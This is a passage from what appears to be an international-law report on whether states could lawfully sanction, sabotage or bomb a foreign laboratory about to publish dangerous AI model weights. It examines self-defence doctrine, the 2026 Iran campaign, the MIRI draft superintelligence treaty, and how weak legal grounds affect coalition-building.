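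The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, gave a fuller justification on 21 April. *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) describes the campaign as the latest round of an "ongoing international armed conflict" with Iran. Just Security's commentary on the statement notes that Rubinstein no longer relied on the imminent threat mentioned in the March letter. It also objects that his argument confuses two bodies of law. The existence of an armed conflict determines which rules govern the fighting, but does not settle who had the right to start it. Russia had been in an armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014, but that did not make its 2022 invasion lawful.

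Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) describes a broad consensus among international lawyers that the 2026 campaign was unlawful. Even Schmitt, who had been open to justifying Israel's 2025 strikes, wrote with two colleagues shortly before the campaign that no similar justification existed. Yet Canada and Australia supported the operation within hours, while Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand avoided judging whether it was lawful. Spain and Italy said the operation was unlawful, France criticised it, and China and Russia condemned it. The African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response.

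This mild reaction does not make preventive strikes lawful, because some of the states that tolerated the campaign did not claim that it was legal. Belgium's foreign minister said the way it was conducted did not comply with international norms, but called it justified for global security. The United States claimed self-defence in a continuing conflict, not a right to prevent future dangers. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state that defends its conduct by invoking an exception to a rule confirms the rule. Khachatryan (2026) sees a pattern of American disregard for the ban on force, running from the 2025 strikes through the raid on Caracas in January 2026 to the war with Iran. Repeated violations could eventually weaken the ban, but only if many more states accepted such conduct as lawful.

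A could not use the American argument in any case, because A and R have never fought. The American claim of a continuing conflict with Iran, however weak it may be, relied on decades of hostility, missile exchanges and attacks by armed groups that Iran supported. A could claim only that a dangerous capability was about to spread, and the Security Council rejected a claim of that kind in 1981.

### Striking before publication

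Even if a court accepted the last-window test and treated an attack on A as imminent, A would still have to show that force was necessary, meaning that peaceful alternatives were unavailable or exhausted. As with the plea of necessity, it would first have to try negotiation and the Council. Critics of the 2026 campaign objected that diplomacy had not been exhausted. The United States said that it had exhausted peaceful measures, but Omani mediators had said shortly before the attack that technical talks would continue the following week.

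An air strike would also be unnecessary if a less violent measure could stop the release. If A could enter the laboratory's network and encrypt the weights, it could not justify killing the people in the building. The cyber operation might itself be unlawful, but its availability would still count against the strike.

A strike might not even prevent the release. A model of several trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, depending on the format, and fits on a few ordinary hard drives. A laboratory preparing to publish the model probably has backups, perhaps in several cities or with a cloud company abroad. Bombing the main site might destroy some computers and lead the staff to publish at once. A could call the strike necessary only if it had good evidence that the strike would destroy or secure every copy, which it seldom would.

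To judge proportionality, lawyers usually ask whether the defender used more force than it needed to stop the attack, and some also compare the harm on each side. Neither test gives a clear answer when nobody has attacked. Senaratne and Mahingoda argue that this makes proportionality very hard to apply to anticipatory force in general. A's strike would almost certainly kill people, while the deaths it might prevent would be speculative. A strike on a single storage building at night, after a warning to evacuate, would be much easier to defend than a campaign against R's power stations and data centres. If A killed the laboratory's engineers, it would also have to answer for targeting civilians, as Israel did over killing Iranian nuclear scientists.

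In a wartime attack in March 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf, amid claims that commercial cloud services might be supporting American targeting. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, argues that a commercial data centre supporting military AI can in some circumstances be a lawful military target. But that rule covers the choice of targets once a war has begun, and it gives A no right to start one. Nor would a laboratory whose model serves the general public become a military target just because the model is powerful.

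### Striking after publication

Once others have copied the weights, force against R can do little to defend A, because destroying the original does not affect the copies, many of which are outside R. A strike in the first minutes might interrupt the downloads before anyone completed one, but A would need to be ready to attack as soon as the download page opened, and it would still be responding to a publication rather than an armed attack.

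International law forbids A from bombing the laboratory to punish R or to discourage another release. The General Assembly stated in its 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations that states must refrain from reprisals involving force, and the International Court of Justice treated the declaration as evidence of customary law in *Nicaragua*. The court also held that the American operations in that case were unnecessary, partly because they began months after the Salvadoran government had repulsed the rebels' main offensive. Self-defence has to stop a danger that still exists, and bombing the laboratory would not make the published model any less dangerous.

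If the laboratory were about to release a second, more capable model, A would again have to show that an attack was imminent to justify using force to prevent the release. If criminals had already used the first model to kill people in A, it would be easier to predict misuse of the second, but A would still have no evidence that R or any identified group had decided to attack.

A has a much better claim of self-defence against people who use the model to attack it. If A found a group about to spread an engineered virus, it would face an identifiable attacker with a plan, and many states would accept force if the police could not stop the group. The target would be the group's workshop, which might be in R, in A itself or in a country that had objected to the release.

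### The "unwilling or unable" argument

If the laboratory is private, A might argue that it is attacking only a dangerous company that R will not control, not R itself. The United States and several other governments accept a similar doctrine for terrorist groups. They hold that a state attacked by such a group may use force against the group on another state's territory, without that state's consent, if that state is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. Terranova's examples include Israel's operations against the PLO in Lebanon, Turkey's against militants in northern Iraq in the 1990s and the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. The doctrine grew out of the law of neutrality, which allowed a country at war to act against enemy forces in a neutral country that failed to expel them.

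The doctrine is much disputed. Its supporters say that a state should not have to accept repeated attacks merely because the attackers are in another country. Governments including Mexico and Brazil object, fearing that powerful states will use it to enter weaker ones at will. The International Court of Justice has not endorsed it. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall, the court described Article 51 as recognising self-defence against an armed attack by one state on another. A year later, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, it declined to decide whether a state may respond to large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

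R might well be "unwilling" in the ordinary sense, since it knows about the release and has chosen not to stop it. This would not help A, because the doctrine concerns where a state may defend itself after a non-state group has attacked, not what counts as an attack. The laboratory has not attacked anyone and is not planning to, so R's refusal to restrain it is at most a failure of due diligence, which does not justify force.

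The doctrine becomes relevant if a group inside R uses the released model to carry out an armed attack on A. Writers whom Terranova cites would then ask whether R had made such attacks a crime, investigated them, arrested or extradited those responsible, and complied with any relevant Council resolutions. If R had done none of this and refused A's requests, A could make the argument that the United States made about the Islamic State in Syria. That argument would justify force against the group, but not against the laboratory that had published the model months earlier.

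In AI cases, the "unable" half of the doctrine could allow force against many countries that had nothing to do with the release. A poor country might be unable to find someone who was using R's model on rented servers to attack hospitals abroad. Terranova predicts that the doctrine would affect the least developed countries most, and recommends dropping inability as a ground for force, leaving only unwillingness. She also proposes investment in defences against AI. Her concern about sovereignty applies strongly to a weight release, because the countries where attackers operate may have had no say over publication and may lack the skill to control what followed.

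### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists expect states to attack one another's AI projects regardless of the law. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argued that the first state to build superintelligent AI might be able to dominate the others, so its rivals would sabotage any project that came close, through cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage would discourage all states from racing ahead.

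This account predicts and recommends conduct but gives no legal ground for it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, find it unclear whether the account describes how states will behave or how they should. They also doubt the prediction. AI improves gradually and partly out of sight, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable, so a government may not know when to act or whether its attack has worked. They add that most people still regard training a model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable.

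The theory also fits a weight release poorly. It mainly addresses the fear that one state will gain a decisive lead, but a state that publishes its best model gives much of its lead away. A comment defending the theory under Wildeford and Delaney's article even describes stealing a rival's weights as a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between states. R's release would narrow the gap for everyone without a theft. A is worried that terrorists and criminals will obtain the model, and threatening R's data centres would not deter them once they have it.

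Even if states began to sabotage AI projects regularly, secret operations that governments deny would be weak evidence of a new customary rule. One draft treaty tries to provide a legal basis by invoking Article 51, but until states adopt such a treaty, even an open threat to bomb any laboratory about to publish a dangerous model would probably be unlawful. The International Court of Justice explained in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that if a particular use of force would be illegal, so is a stated readiness to use it.

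## Whether a treaty could authorise enforcement in advance

State A's non-forcible claims are weak because no rule specifically covers weight release, R may not be in breach until the laboratory publishes, and no particular state can show an injury before an attack. Governments could settle all three points in a treaty before any laboratory announced a release date. Some AI researchers would go further and have states authorise sabotage of AI facilities and military strikes on them in advance.

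### What a treaty would add

Suppose R had joined a treaty that required each party to test any model above an agreed level of capability, let foreign inspectors check the results, and keep the weights private until the tests were finished. A could then point to the rule R was breaking, instead of asking a court to extend pollution cases to software. If the treaty also required parties to pause a release as soon as inspectors asked, R would be in breach on the day it refused, and A could begin countermeasures with most of the 30 days left. The parties could also agree that any of them may respond to a breach, which would settle the dispute over collective countermeasures between them.

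Agreed penalties are simpler still. If R has accepted that the other parties may cut off its chip supply when it breaks the rules, they need no separate legal justification for doing so, provided the treaty also deals with R's rights under trade agreements.

### The chemical weapons and nuclear models

Two existing systems work roughly this way, and neither gives its members a right to use force. Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out increasingly severe penalties. The convention's Executive Council first asks a party to correct a problem by a deadline. If the party fails, the Conference, in which every party has a seat, may suspend its rights under the convention. Where prohibited activities could seriously damage the convention's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures "in conformity with international law". Because of that condition, a recommendation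 does not make an unlawful measure lawful. In particularly grave cases, the Conference must take the matter to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

Collective measures under the Chemical Weapons Convention can take years, as they did with Syria, which joined in 2013. In April 2020 investigators concluded that Syria's air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017, and the Conference suspended the country's voting rights in 2021. The Conference first used its power to recommend collective measures on 30 November 2023. It advised parties to stop certain chemicals, equipment and technology from reaching Syria, according to the OPCW (2023), which runs the convention. When the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites in 2018, Britain defended the strikes as humanitarian intervention and did not claim that the convention authorised them.

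The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the agency's board. The board must call on the state to correct any non-compliance and must report it to the Security Council. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation counted only six cases of non-compliance (VCDNP, 2022).

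The board has reported Iran to the Council twice, with very different results. After the first report, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. The board reported Iran again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. It had found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia and China voted against the second referral, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considered Council action unlikely. Eight days after the referral, the two countries vetoed an extension for the experts who monitor the sanctions on Iran, although 11 members voted for it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

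A similar agency for AI would help A in the Council, because a finding by international inspectors is more persuasive than an evaluation by A's own experts. R's ally could still veto any resolution that followed.

The Iranian case also shows that force can disrupt inspection. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the 2025 strikes and has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. Its ambassador told the board that the attacks had made safe access impossible. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium before the strikes, and it does not know how much is left.

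### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The fullest proposal for an AI treaty with its own enforcement powers comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers believe that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out 15 articles with a commentary on each. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the articles.

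The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which would act by consensus. A technical body would track AI chips and monitor how their owners used them. The parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². They would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. The deadlines would be much shorter than in the chemical weapons system. A party accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself, and once the Executive Council called for an inspection, the host state would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

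Article XII of the draft, "Protective Actions", covers enforcement. It opens by describing superintelligence as a threat to every party and cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. It adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because the threat could grow so fast.

A party may act if it has credible evidence that someone is pursuing, or imminently intends to pursue, activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the main articles. The target can be a state or a private group, inside or outside the agreement. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party must first try milder steps, such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The permitted actions range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military attacks on AI hardware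 and facilities.

Several clauses limit these powers. The acting state must minimise harm to civilians, though only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not annex territory or try to change the government. At the outset, or as soon as security permits, it must publicly identify its targets, explain its purpose and state what would make it stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended.

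In return, the other parties promise not to treat such an action as aggression or respond to it with reprisals or sanctions. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and may call for penalties if the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted.

The review is weaker than it looks. Because the Executive Council needs consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against its own strike. Parties also do not need the Council's permission beforehand, and each decides for itself whether the evidence is credible and whether the emergency is too urgent for sanctions.

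### Whether the draft covers a weight release

The draft's rules cover training, research, chips and the creation or deployment of superintelligence. No article prohibits publishing a model's weights, so State R's laboratory could release its model without breaking the rules.

Article I comes closest in spirit to prohibiting R's release. It forbids parties to deploy superintelligence, and publishing the weights of such a system would surely count as deployment. But the draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and R's model falls far short of that. Article I also bans activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, but only "as described in this Agreement", and none of the descriptions mentions releasing a model.

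Article VIII bars parties from sharing prohibited research, including by "publishing" it. This could cover a paper explaining how the laboratory trained its model, if the technical body had banned research into those methods. The weights are produced by those methods but do not describe them, so A would have to stretch the article's meaning to cover them.

R might have breached Article IV before the weights were released. If the laboratory trained the model after R joined and used more than 10²⁴ operations, R broke the agreement by allowing the training, whatever happened to the weights afterwards. The draft would also presume that the laboratory was trying to build superintelligence. The limit is low by current standards, since training DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, took about three times as much computing. If the laboratory finished training before R joined, Article IV would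 restrict only further training of the model.

The draft does not try to recall models already in circulation. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues take the view that stopping people from using public weights is not feasible but preventing large modifications is, so the draft caps further training of older models at 10²³ operations. That cap would do little about R's model, because stripping out safeguards usually takes far less computing than 10²² operations, the level below which the draft requires no oversight.

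Elsewhere, in a list of steps governments could take now, the paper suggests that the United States work with China on standards for open-weight models and for evaluating biological and similar risks. A treaty that covered State R would have to turn that suggestion into a binding article, with a threshold and a duty to withhold the weights.

### The case for writing force into the text

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that arms control agreements often leave the possibility of force unstated. They state it explicitly because they consider deterrence central to the agreement, and think that deterrence works better when every government knows what will happen if it cheats. They also argue that states will act against a threat of this size whatever a treaty provides, so it is better to set limits in advance. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as a way to avert military conflict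 by giving frightened governments inspections and a disputes procedure to use before they resort to force.

This is a serious argument about strategy. A government that might otherwise bomb a data centre on a rumour could wait five days for an explanation if it trusted the process. The precedents in the commentary are much weaker evidence that the strikes would be lawful. Among them, the sanctions on Iran came from the Security Council, no state has offered a legal defence of the Stuxnet worm, most lawyers who commented thought the June 2025 strikes on Iran unlawful, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 relied on a disputed reading of Council resolutions. According to the commentary, precedents show only that a measure is feasible, not that it will work.

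Abecassis, one of the four authors, has also described the proposal as a "defensive military coalition". Existing defensive alliances don't claim such a wide power. NATO members promise to help one another if an armed attack occurs, and their treaty cites Article 51 without expanding it.

### States that never joined

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. The Permanent Court of International Justice applied this principle in 1932, when France argued that the Treaty of Versailles had ended old customs-free zones on the Swiss border. The court held that the treaty could not take away Swiss rights because Switzerland was not a party to it.

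Article XII of the draft allows action against a non-party for activities "in violation of" the agreement, but a state cannot violate an agreement it never joined. If R does not join, it cannot breach the draft, so A cannot take countermeasures against it on that ground.

The appeal to Article 51 does not solve this. MIRI's summary describes the draft in one place as acknowledging a right to conduct narrow military operations and in another as authorising them. If Article XII only acknowledges a right that states already have, it adds nothing, and a state that bombed R's laboratory would still have to prove an armed attack or at least an imminent one. If it authorises more than that, the parties are trying to give one another permission to attack a state outside the treaty, which they have no power to give. Their duties under the Charter override any conflicting agreement, and a treaty that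 conflicts with a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression, is void.

The promise not to retaliate has the same limit, because R and its ally would not have made it. If A attacked R, R could claim self-defence and ask its ally for help.

A treaty with nearly universal membership could in principle gradually change how states read Article 51, because agreement among the UN Charter's parties can affect its interpretation. But those parties include R and its ally, and most governments have so far resisted much smaller extensions of self-defence. A Charter amendment would bind R without its consent, but it would need ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

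The parties can still put pressure on R by lawful means. The draft would deny advanced chips to non-parties, which could be very effective if the coalition included the United States and China. Most of this pressure would be retorsion, subject to WTO rules. MIRI notes that signatories would not have to enforce the ban against outsiders themselves, but would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to enforce it.

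### Consent given in advance

A state that joins the treaty can agree to acts that would otherwise violate its rights. The International Law Commission accepts that a state may consent to an act in advance, and governments regularly agree in treaties to foreign bases and inspections. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can also consent in advance to an attack that its government may oppose when it happens.

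The African Union's founding treaty is the best evidence that a treaty can authorise enforcement in advance. In it, the member states gave the Union a right to intervene in any of them in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. But an assembly of all the members must decide whether to intervene, and it has been reluctant to do so. In January 2016 it declined to send troops to Burundi against the government's wishes.

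The Cyprus dispute shows the risk of vaguer clauses. A 1960 treaty allowed Greece, Turkey and Britain each to take "action" to restore the island's constitutional order if they could not agree on a joint response. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in 1974 after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers. Cyprus has argued that "action" never included force, and that the clause would conflict with the Charter if it did. No court has settled the question, and Turkish troops are still on the island.

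The MIRI draft avoids the ambiguity over force because it expressly mentions military action. But it is riskier than the African Union's treaty in that any party may decide on its own that the conditions are met. Article XII also does not state that a party consents to strikes on its territory. A would have to infer consent from the promise not to treat strikes as aggression, and courts should be slow to infer something so important.

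Even if R had clearly consented, it might withdraw that consent on the day of the strike. One view is that a treaty promise binds R until it leaves by the agreed procedure, since a promise that R could cancel at the last moment would mean very little. The opposing view is that consent must still exist when the troops arrive. The International Court of Justice gave this view some support in 2005, when it held that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops at any time and without formalities. That consent was largely informal, however, so the ruling does not settle what happens when a treaty sets a notice period.

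The second view seems safer where the use of force is concerned, because the first would let a state give up the Charter's protection years in advance. R's objection might still breach the treaty, and the other parties could then respond with penalties or countermeasures, but not with force.

Advance consent is much less controversial for measures short of force. R could agree to let inspectors hold part of an encryption key to its most capable models, so that no laboratory could publish a model on its own. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for hardware, in which switches would let the United States and China disable each other's chip clusters.

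A treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening force in violation of the Charter. If the coalition had announced that it would bomb laboratories in countries that stayed out, R could later argue that it had joined under such a threat. Economic pressure does not normally void a treaty.

### States that have left

The draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and the equipment for making more. Under Article XV, a state that has left "remains subject to Protective Actions" if credible evidence shows that it is trying to build or deploy superintelligence.

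A treaty can impose some duties that outlast membership, and a state that leaves remains responsible for its earlier breaches. Article XV takes a slightly different approach by describing the departing state as a non-party. It therefore depends on the claim that Article XII applies to everyone, which is no stronger against a former member than against a state that never joined.

The commentary uses North Korea as its precedent. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and the Security Council imposed sanctions in Resolution 1718 after it tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed them under its own powers, so they would have been just as binding if North Korea had never joined the NPT. The resolution did not authorise anyone to attack North Korea. Scher and colleagues concede that the sanctions did not stop the weapons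 programme.

The question may soon arise again. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported on such a debate in November. If Iran left the NPT, it would still be responsible for past breaches of its inspection duties, but leaving would not give other states a right to bomb it.

### State R as a party, a non-party or a former party

A treaty would cover State R's release only if it had an article on weights, which the MIRI draft lacks. Such an article would help A most if R were a party. Inspectors could then ask for the model on day 1, and a refusal would be a breach that allowed agreed penalties and countermeasures before publication. If State D had also joined, it would have to take down copies hosted on its territory, which A cannot lawfully force it to do now. Bombing the laboratory would still be unlawful unless R had clearly consented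 to it and, on the safer view, had not withdrawn that consent.

If R had never joined, the treaty could not oblige it to delay the release or admit inspectors. A, B and C could still apply the economic pressure open to them now, and the treaty's testing standard would strengthen their due diligence claim. R could answer that it had deliberately rejected the standard, and that reply would be stronger if many other states had rejected it too.

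If the treaty required 12 months' notice to withdraw and R gave notice on the day of the announcement, R would still be bound when it released the weights on day 30. After the 12 months, R could publish its next model as a non-party. A could still demand reparation for any wrongful act R committed while it was a party, such as hiding chips it had promised to hand over, and could use countermeasures to obtain that reparation.

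## How weak legal grounds affect legitimacy and the willingness to join a coalition

Until states agree on a treaty about weight releases, A, B and C have to recruit partners on existing legal grounds. Those grounds are adequate for most ordinary trade restrictions, doubtful for a freeze of R's reserves and very poor for an air strike. A powerful government can act on poor grounds, but it will find it harder to persuade other governments to lend bases, share intelligence or give up trade with R, because they must defend their own part to their courts, parliaments and voters.

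### Kosovo and the verdict "illegal but legitimate"

An action is legal if it conforms to the law and legitimate, as political scientists use the word, if people accept it as rightful. The two usually go together, but they did not in 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop the repression of Kosovo's Albanian majority. The Security Council had called the situation a threat to peace the previous September but had not authorised force, and Russia would have vetoed any attempt to do so.

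An independent commission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the former Swedish minister Carl Tham concluded in 2000 that NATO's 1999 Kosovo campaign was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the UN Security Council had not approved it, but the commission considered it legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. The commissioners did not want legality and legitimacy to remain in conflict, so they proposed conditions that future interventions should meet.

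Other governments were divided. Two days after the bombing began, Russia asked the Council to demand that it stop, and 12 of the 15 members voted against. *Social Cues* (Chu 2025) notes that several non-Western members refrained from condemning NATO. But in April 2000 the Group of 77, which speaks for most developing countries, rejected the idea of a right of humanitarian intervention. Audiences can disagree about whether an action is legitimate, so A has to consider whose acceptance it needs.

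A would struggle to get the same verdict as NATO. Before the bombing, Yugoslav forces had already driven hundreds of thousands of people from their homes, and all 19 NATO governments had agreed to act. R's model has harmed nobody, the evidence against it is a technical evaluation that A may not want to publish, and many governments would like to have such a model. Killing the laboratory's staff would be much harder to forgive than a short, reversible cyber operation to delay the upload. Many governments might forgive such an operation if several independent teams had confirmed the danger and R had refused even to discuss a delay.

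### Responsibility for helping

A state that helps another to break international law can be responsible for doing so. Article 16 of the ILC Articles contains the general rule, which the International Court of Justice accepted as customary law in its Srebrenica judgment. Moynihan (2016), in *Aiding and Assisting*, divides it into four conditions:

- The state must give actual help, such as money, intelligence or the use of a base. Political approval is not enough.
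- The help must contribute significantly to the wrongful act, though the act need not have depended on it.
- The helper must know the circumstances that make the act wrongful.
- The act must be one that would also have been wrongful if the helper had committed it.

Lawyers disagree most about the third condition. Moynihan finds that most commentators think the helper must know, or be virtually certain, that the act is illegal. The Netherlands proposed covering states that should have known, but the International Law Commission did not adopt the proposal. The Commission's commentary also suggests that the helper must intend to facilitate the wrong, a requirement that is not in the article itself.

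The second condition excludes help that is only remotely connected to the unlawful act. Moynihan's example of a significant contribution is a base where bombers refuel on their way to an unlawful attack. By contrast, a state that gives a foreign police force ten jeeps for traffic duty is probably not responsible if the gift frees other jeeps for use in abuses elsewhere.

If B let A's aircraft refuel on the way to bomb R's laboratory, all four conditions would probably be met. B would know the target, and the ban on force binds B as much as A. B might say it had honestly accepted A's "last window" argument, but its own legal advisers would know how few governments endorse it. R or its ally might also claim a right to strike the base in self-defence.

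Economic measures are different because of the fourth condition. Suppose A suspends its aviation treaty with R, and B lends A's airlines money to cover their losses. Because B is not a party to that treaty, B is not responsible for helping A break it. A freeze of R's reserves is riskier for B because, if customary immunity forbids the freeze, that rule binds B too, and B could share responsibility for helping A locate the reserves. But states in a sanctions coalition mostly impose their own measures and are responsible for those. Liability for assistance is therefore a serious obstacle to a military coalition against R but usually a minor one to a sanctions coalition.

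### Bases and intelligence in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 legal advice limited Britain's help to the United States but did not end it. The United States needs permission to launch operations from British bases, and Britain refused it for the attack on Iran on 28 February. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* cites press reports that the Attorney General had warned of complicity in an unlawful act. The Ministerial Code requires British ministers to comply with international law, as Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) points out, so a prime minister cannot easily ignore such advice.

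Iran then fired missiles and drones at Gulf states, and on 1 March Prime Minister Keir Starmer agreed to let American aircraft use the bases to destroy Iranian missiles at their source. The UK government (2026) justified this as collective self-defence of its allies and protection of British lives. In the parliamentary answer *Iran*, defence minister Al Carns (2026) said that Britain considers the legal basis of all its operational support to allies. On 20 March the government extended the permission to strikes on sites used to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon's mandate*.

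Just Security doubted that Britain could keep this defensive help separate from the wider campaign, because the same bases and command systems served both. In July a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, let the United States use British bases for further strikes, which Washington described as a response to attacks on shipping. Xinhua's *Tehran condemns London's decision to allow U.S. use of British bases* (2026) reports that Iran called the decision an act of aggression and warned that anyone who took part would be responsible for the consequences.

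Spain was firmer and barred American forces from using the bases at Rota and Morón for strikes not covered by the UN Charter, according to OPB's *Trump threatens to cut off trade with Spain* (2026). President Trump announced on 3 March that the United States would end all trade with Spain in retaliation, according to Chatham House's *Sánchez's principled stand against Trump matters. So does Merz's silence* (2026). It was unclear how he could do this, since the European Union negotiates trade agreements for all its members. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez answered that Spain would not be "complicit" out of fear of reprisals. The law was only one of his reasons, since he also called the war contrary to Spain's interests and compared it to Iraq and Afghanistan, as PBS reported.

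Refusing an ally can harm a country even if the ally never carries out its threat to restrict trade. After Spain also closed its airspace, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that if NATO members denied the United States bases when it needed them, the arrangement would have to be re-examined (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A small country that depends on A for its defence might decide that joining on doubtful legal grounds is less risky than refusing.

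Governments have also withheld intelligence. In 2025 the United States began killing people on boats that it accused of smuggling drugs. Bertrand (2025) reported in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* that Britain had stopped sharing information about suspected boats in the Caribbean because it considered the attacks illegal and did not want to be complicit. A letter from US legislators Himes and Castro (2025) quotes an order by Colombia's president to suspend dealings with US security agencies while the attacks continued. It also says that the heads of the Dutch intelligence services had described sharing less with the United States in general, citing political misuse of intelligence and human rights. Opinio Juris' *On Notice* (2026) says that Canada also stopped sharing intelligence in connection with the strikes, and Just Security's *The International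 Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* argues that the law requires states to stop such sharing.

The refusals did not stop the United States, which has its own surveillance aircraft and ships. A may depend more on its partners. It would need to know where R's laboratory keeps its backups, which foreign companies plan to host the weights and whether any known group is waiting for them. Partners are more likely to share this information if A wants to warn hospitals or persuade a hosting company than if A might use it to choose targets.

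### Courts, parliaments and the fear of precedent

National institutions can stop a government that wants to help a coalition. In 2003 the Turkish government asked parliament to let about 62,000 American troops enter Iraq through Turkey. The constitution refers to cases that are legitimate under international law, and the president had said that this required a new Security Council resolution. On 1 March, 264 members voted in favour and 250 against, but 19 abstained, so the motion fell three votes short of the majority it needed. Most Turks also opposed the war, and some members might have voted no even if the legal grounds had been stronger.

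Courts have usually acted too late to change a military operation. In 2004 Costa Rica's constitutional court ordered the government to withdraw its support for the Iraq war, and the country asked Washington to remove it from the list of coalition members. In 2005 Germany's highest administrative court sided with an army major who had refused to work on software because it might support the war. The judges expressed serious doubts about the war's legality. If B's government asked an engineer to help sabotage R's laboratory, the engineer might cite that ruling.

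Some states treat a Security Council decision as the normal condition for joining sanctions. India has long said that it follows only UN sanctions. Singapore, a major centre for shipping and electronics, usually does the same, and its 2022 measures against Russia were a rare exception. Swiss law allows the government to adopt sanctions that come from the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or Switzerland's main trading partners. If R's ally vetoed a resolution, A would lose some of these states immediately and have to persuade the others one by one.

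A potential partner may also worry that others will use the precedent against it. The French company Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, both publish model weights, and three Swiss public institutions released an open model called Apertus in September 2025. None of these models is known to be as dangerous as R's. But if France, the United Arab Emirates or Switzerland accepted that one government's evaluation can justify sabotaging a laboratory, a rival could make the same claim about their laboratories. These states would have less to fear from a coalition that applied a published threshold and had independent experts do the testing.

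### What studies of public opinion show

*The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect* (Chapman and Reiter, 2004) tested whether international approval wins public support for a war, using American presidents' approval ratings during all militarised disputes between states from 1945 to 2001. Presidents usually gain some popularity when they use force. The study found that Security Council support increased the gain by up to nine percentage points, after allowing for other influences. Other UN actions and the backing of regional security organisations had no significant effect.

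That result comes from historical cases rather than an experiment. The Council has seldom endorsed an American use of force, and the few wars it did endorse may have been popular for other reasons. *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues, 2011) addressed this problem by combining survey data with an experiment about a hypothetical American intervention in East Timor. Endorsements raised support among people who valued the institution and among those who lacked confidence in the president, for whom they served as a second opinion.

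Foreign publics are more relevant to coalition building. Tago and Ikeda's *An 'A' for Effort* (2013) reports an experiment on Japanese support for American military action. According to an LSE summary (2015), the United States won more support if it sought Security Council approval and met a Chinese or Russian veto than if it bypassed the Council. The attempt at UN diplomacy also mattered more to the Japanese public than the number of countries taking part. Matsumura and Tago's *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization* (2019) found that British or French vetoes did more damage than Chinese or Russian ones, because people do not expect Britain or France to oppose the United States.

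These results give A a reason to bring a draft to the Council even if R's ally will certainly veto it. The public would learn little about the merits from the ally's veto, since everyone expects it. A veto or public criticism by one of A's own friends would be much worse. A should therefore settle the text with its friends before the vote, even if the agreed text asks only for a short delay.

Chu's more recent work challenges the idea that legality produces these effects. It draws on historical polls, case studies, nine surveys and experiments in the United States, Japan and Egypt, and a survey of British members of parliament. Americans supported humanitarian interventions more when NATO endorsed them, and adding the Council's endorsement made little difference. British members of parliament preferred an intervention backed only by NATO to one backed only by the Council, although only the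 Council can make an intervention lawful. Egyptians paid little attention to either body and more to the Arab League. Chu concludes that people look for approval from the group of countries they identify with.

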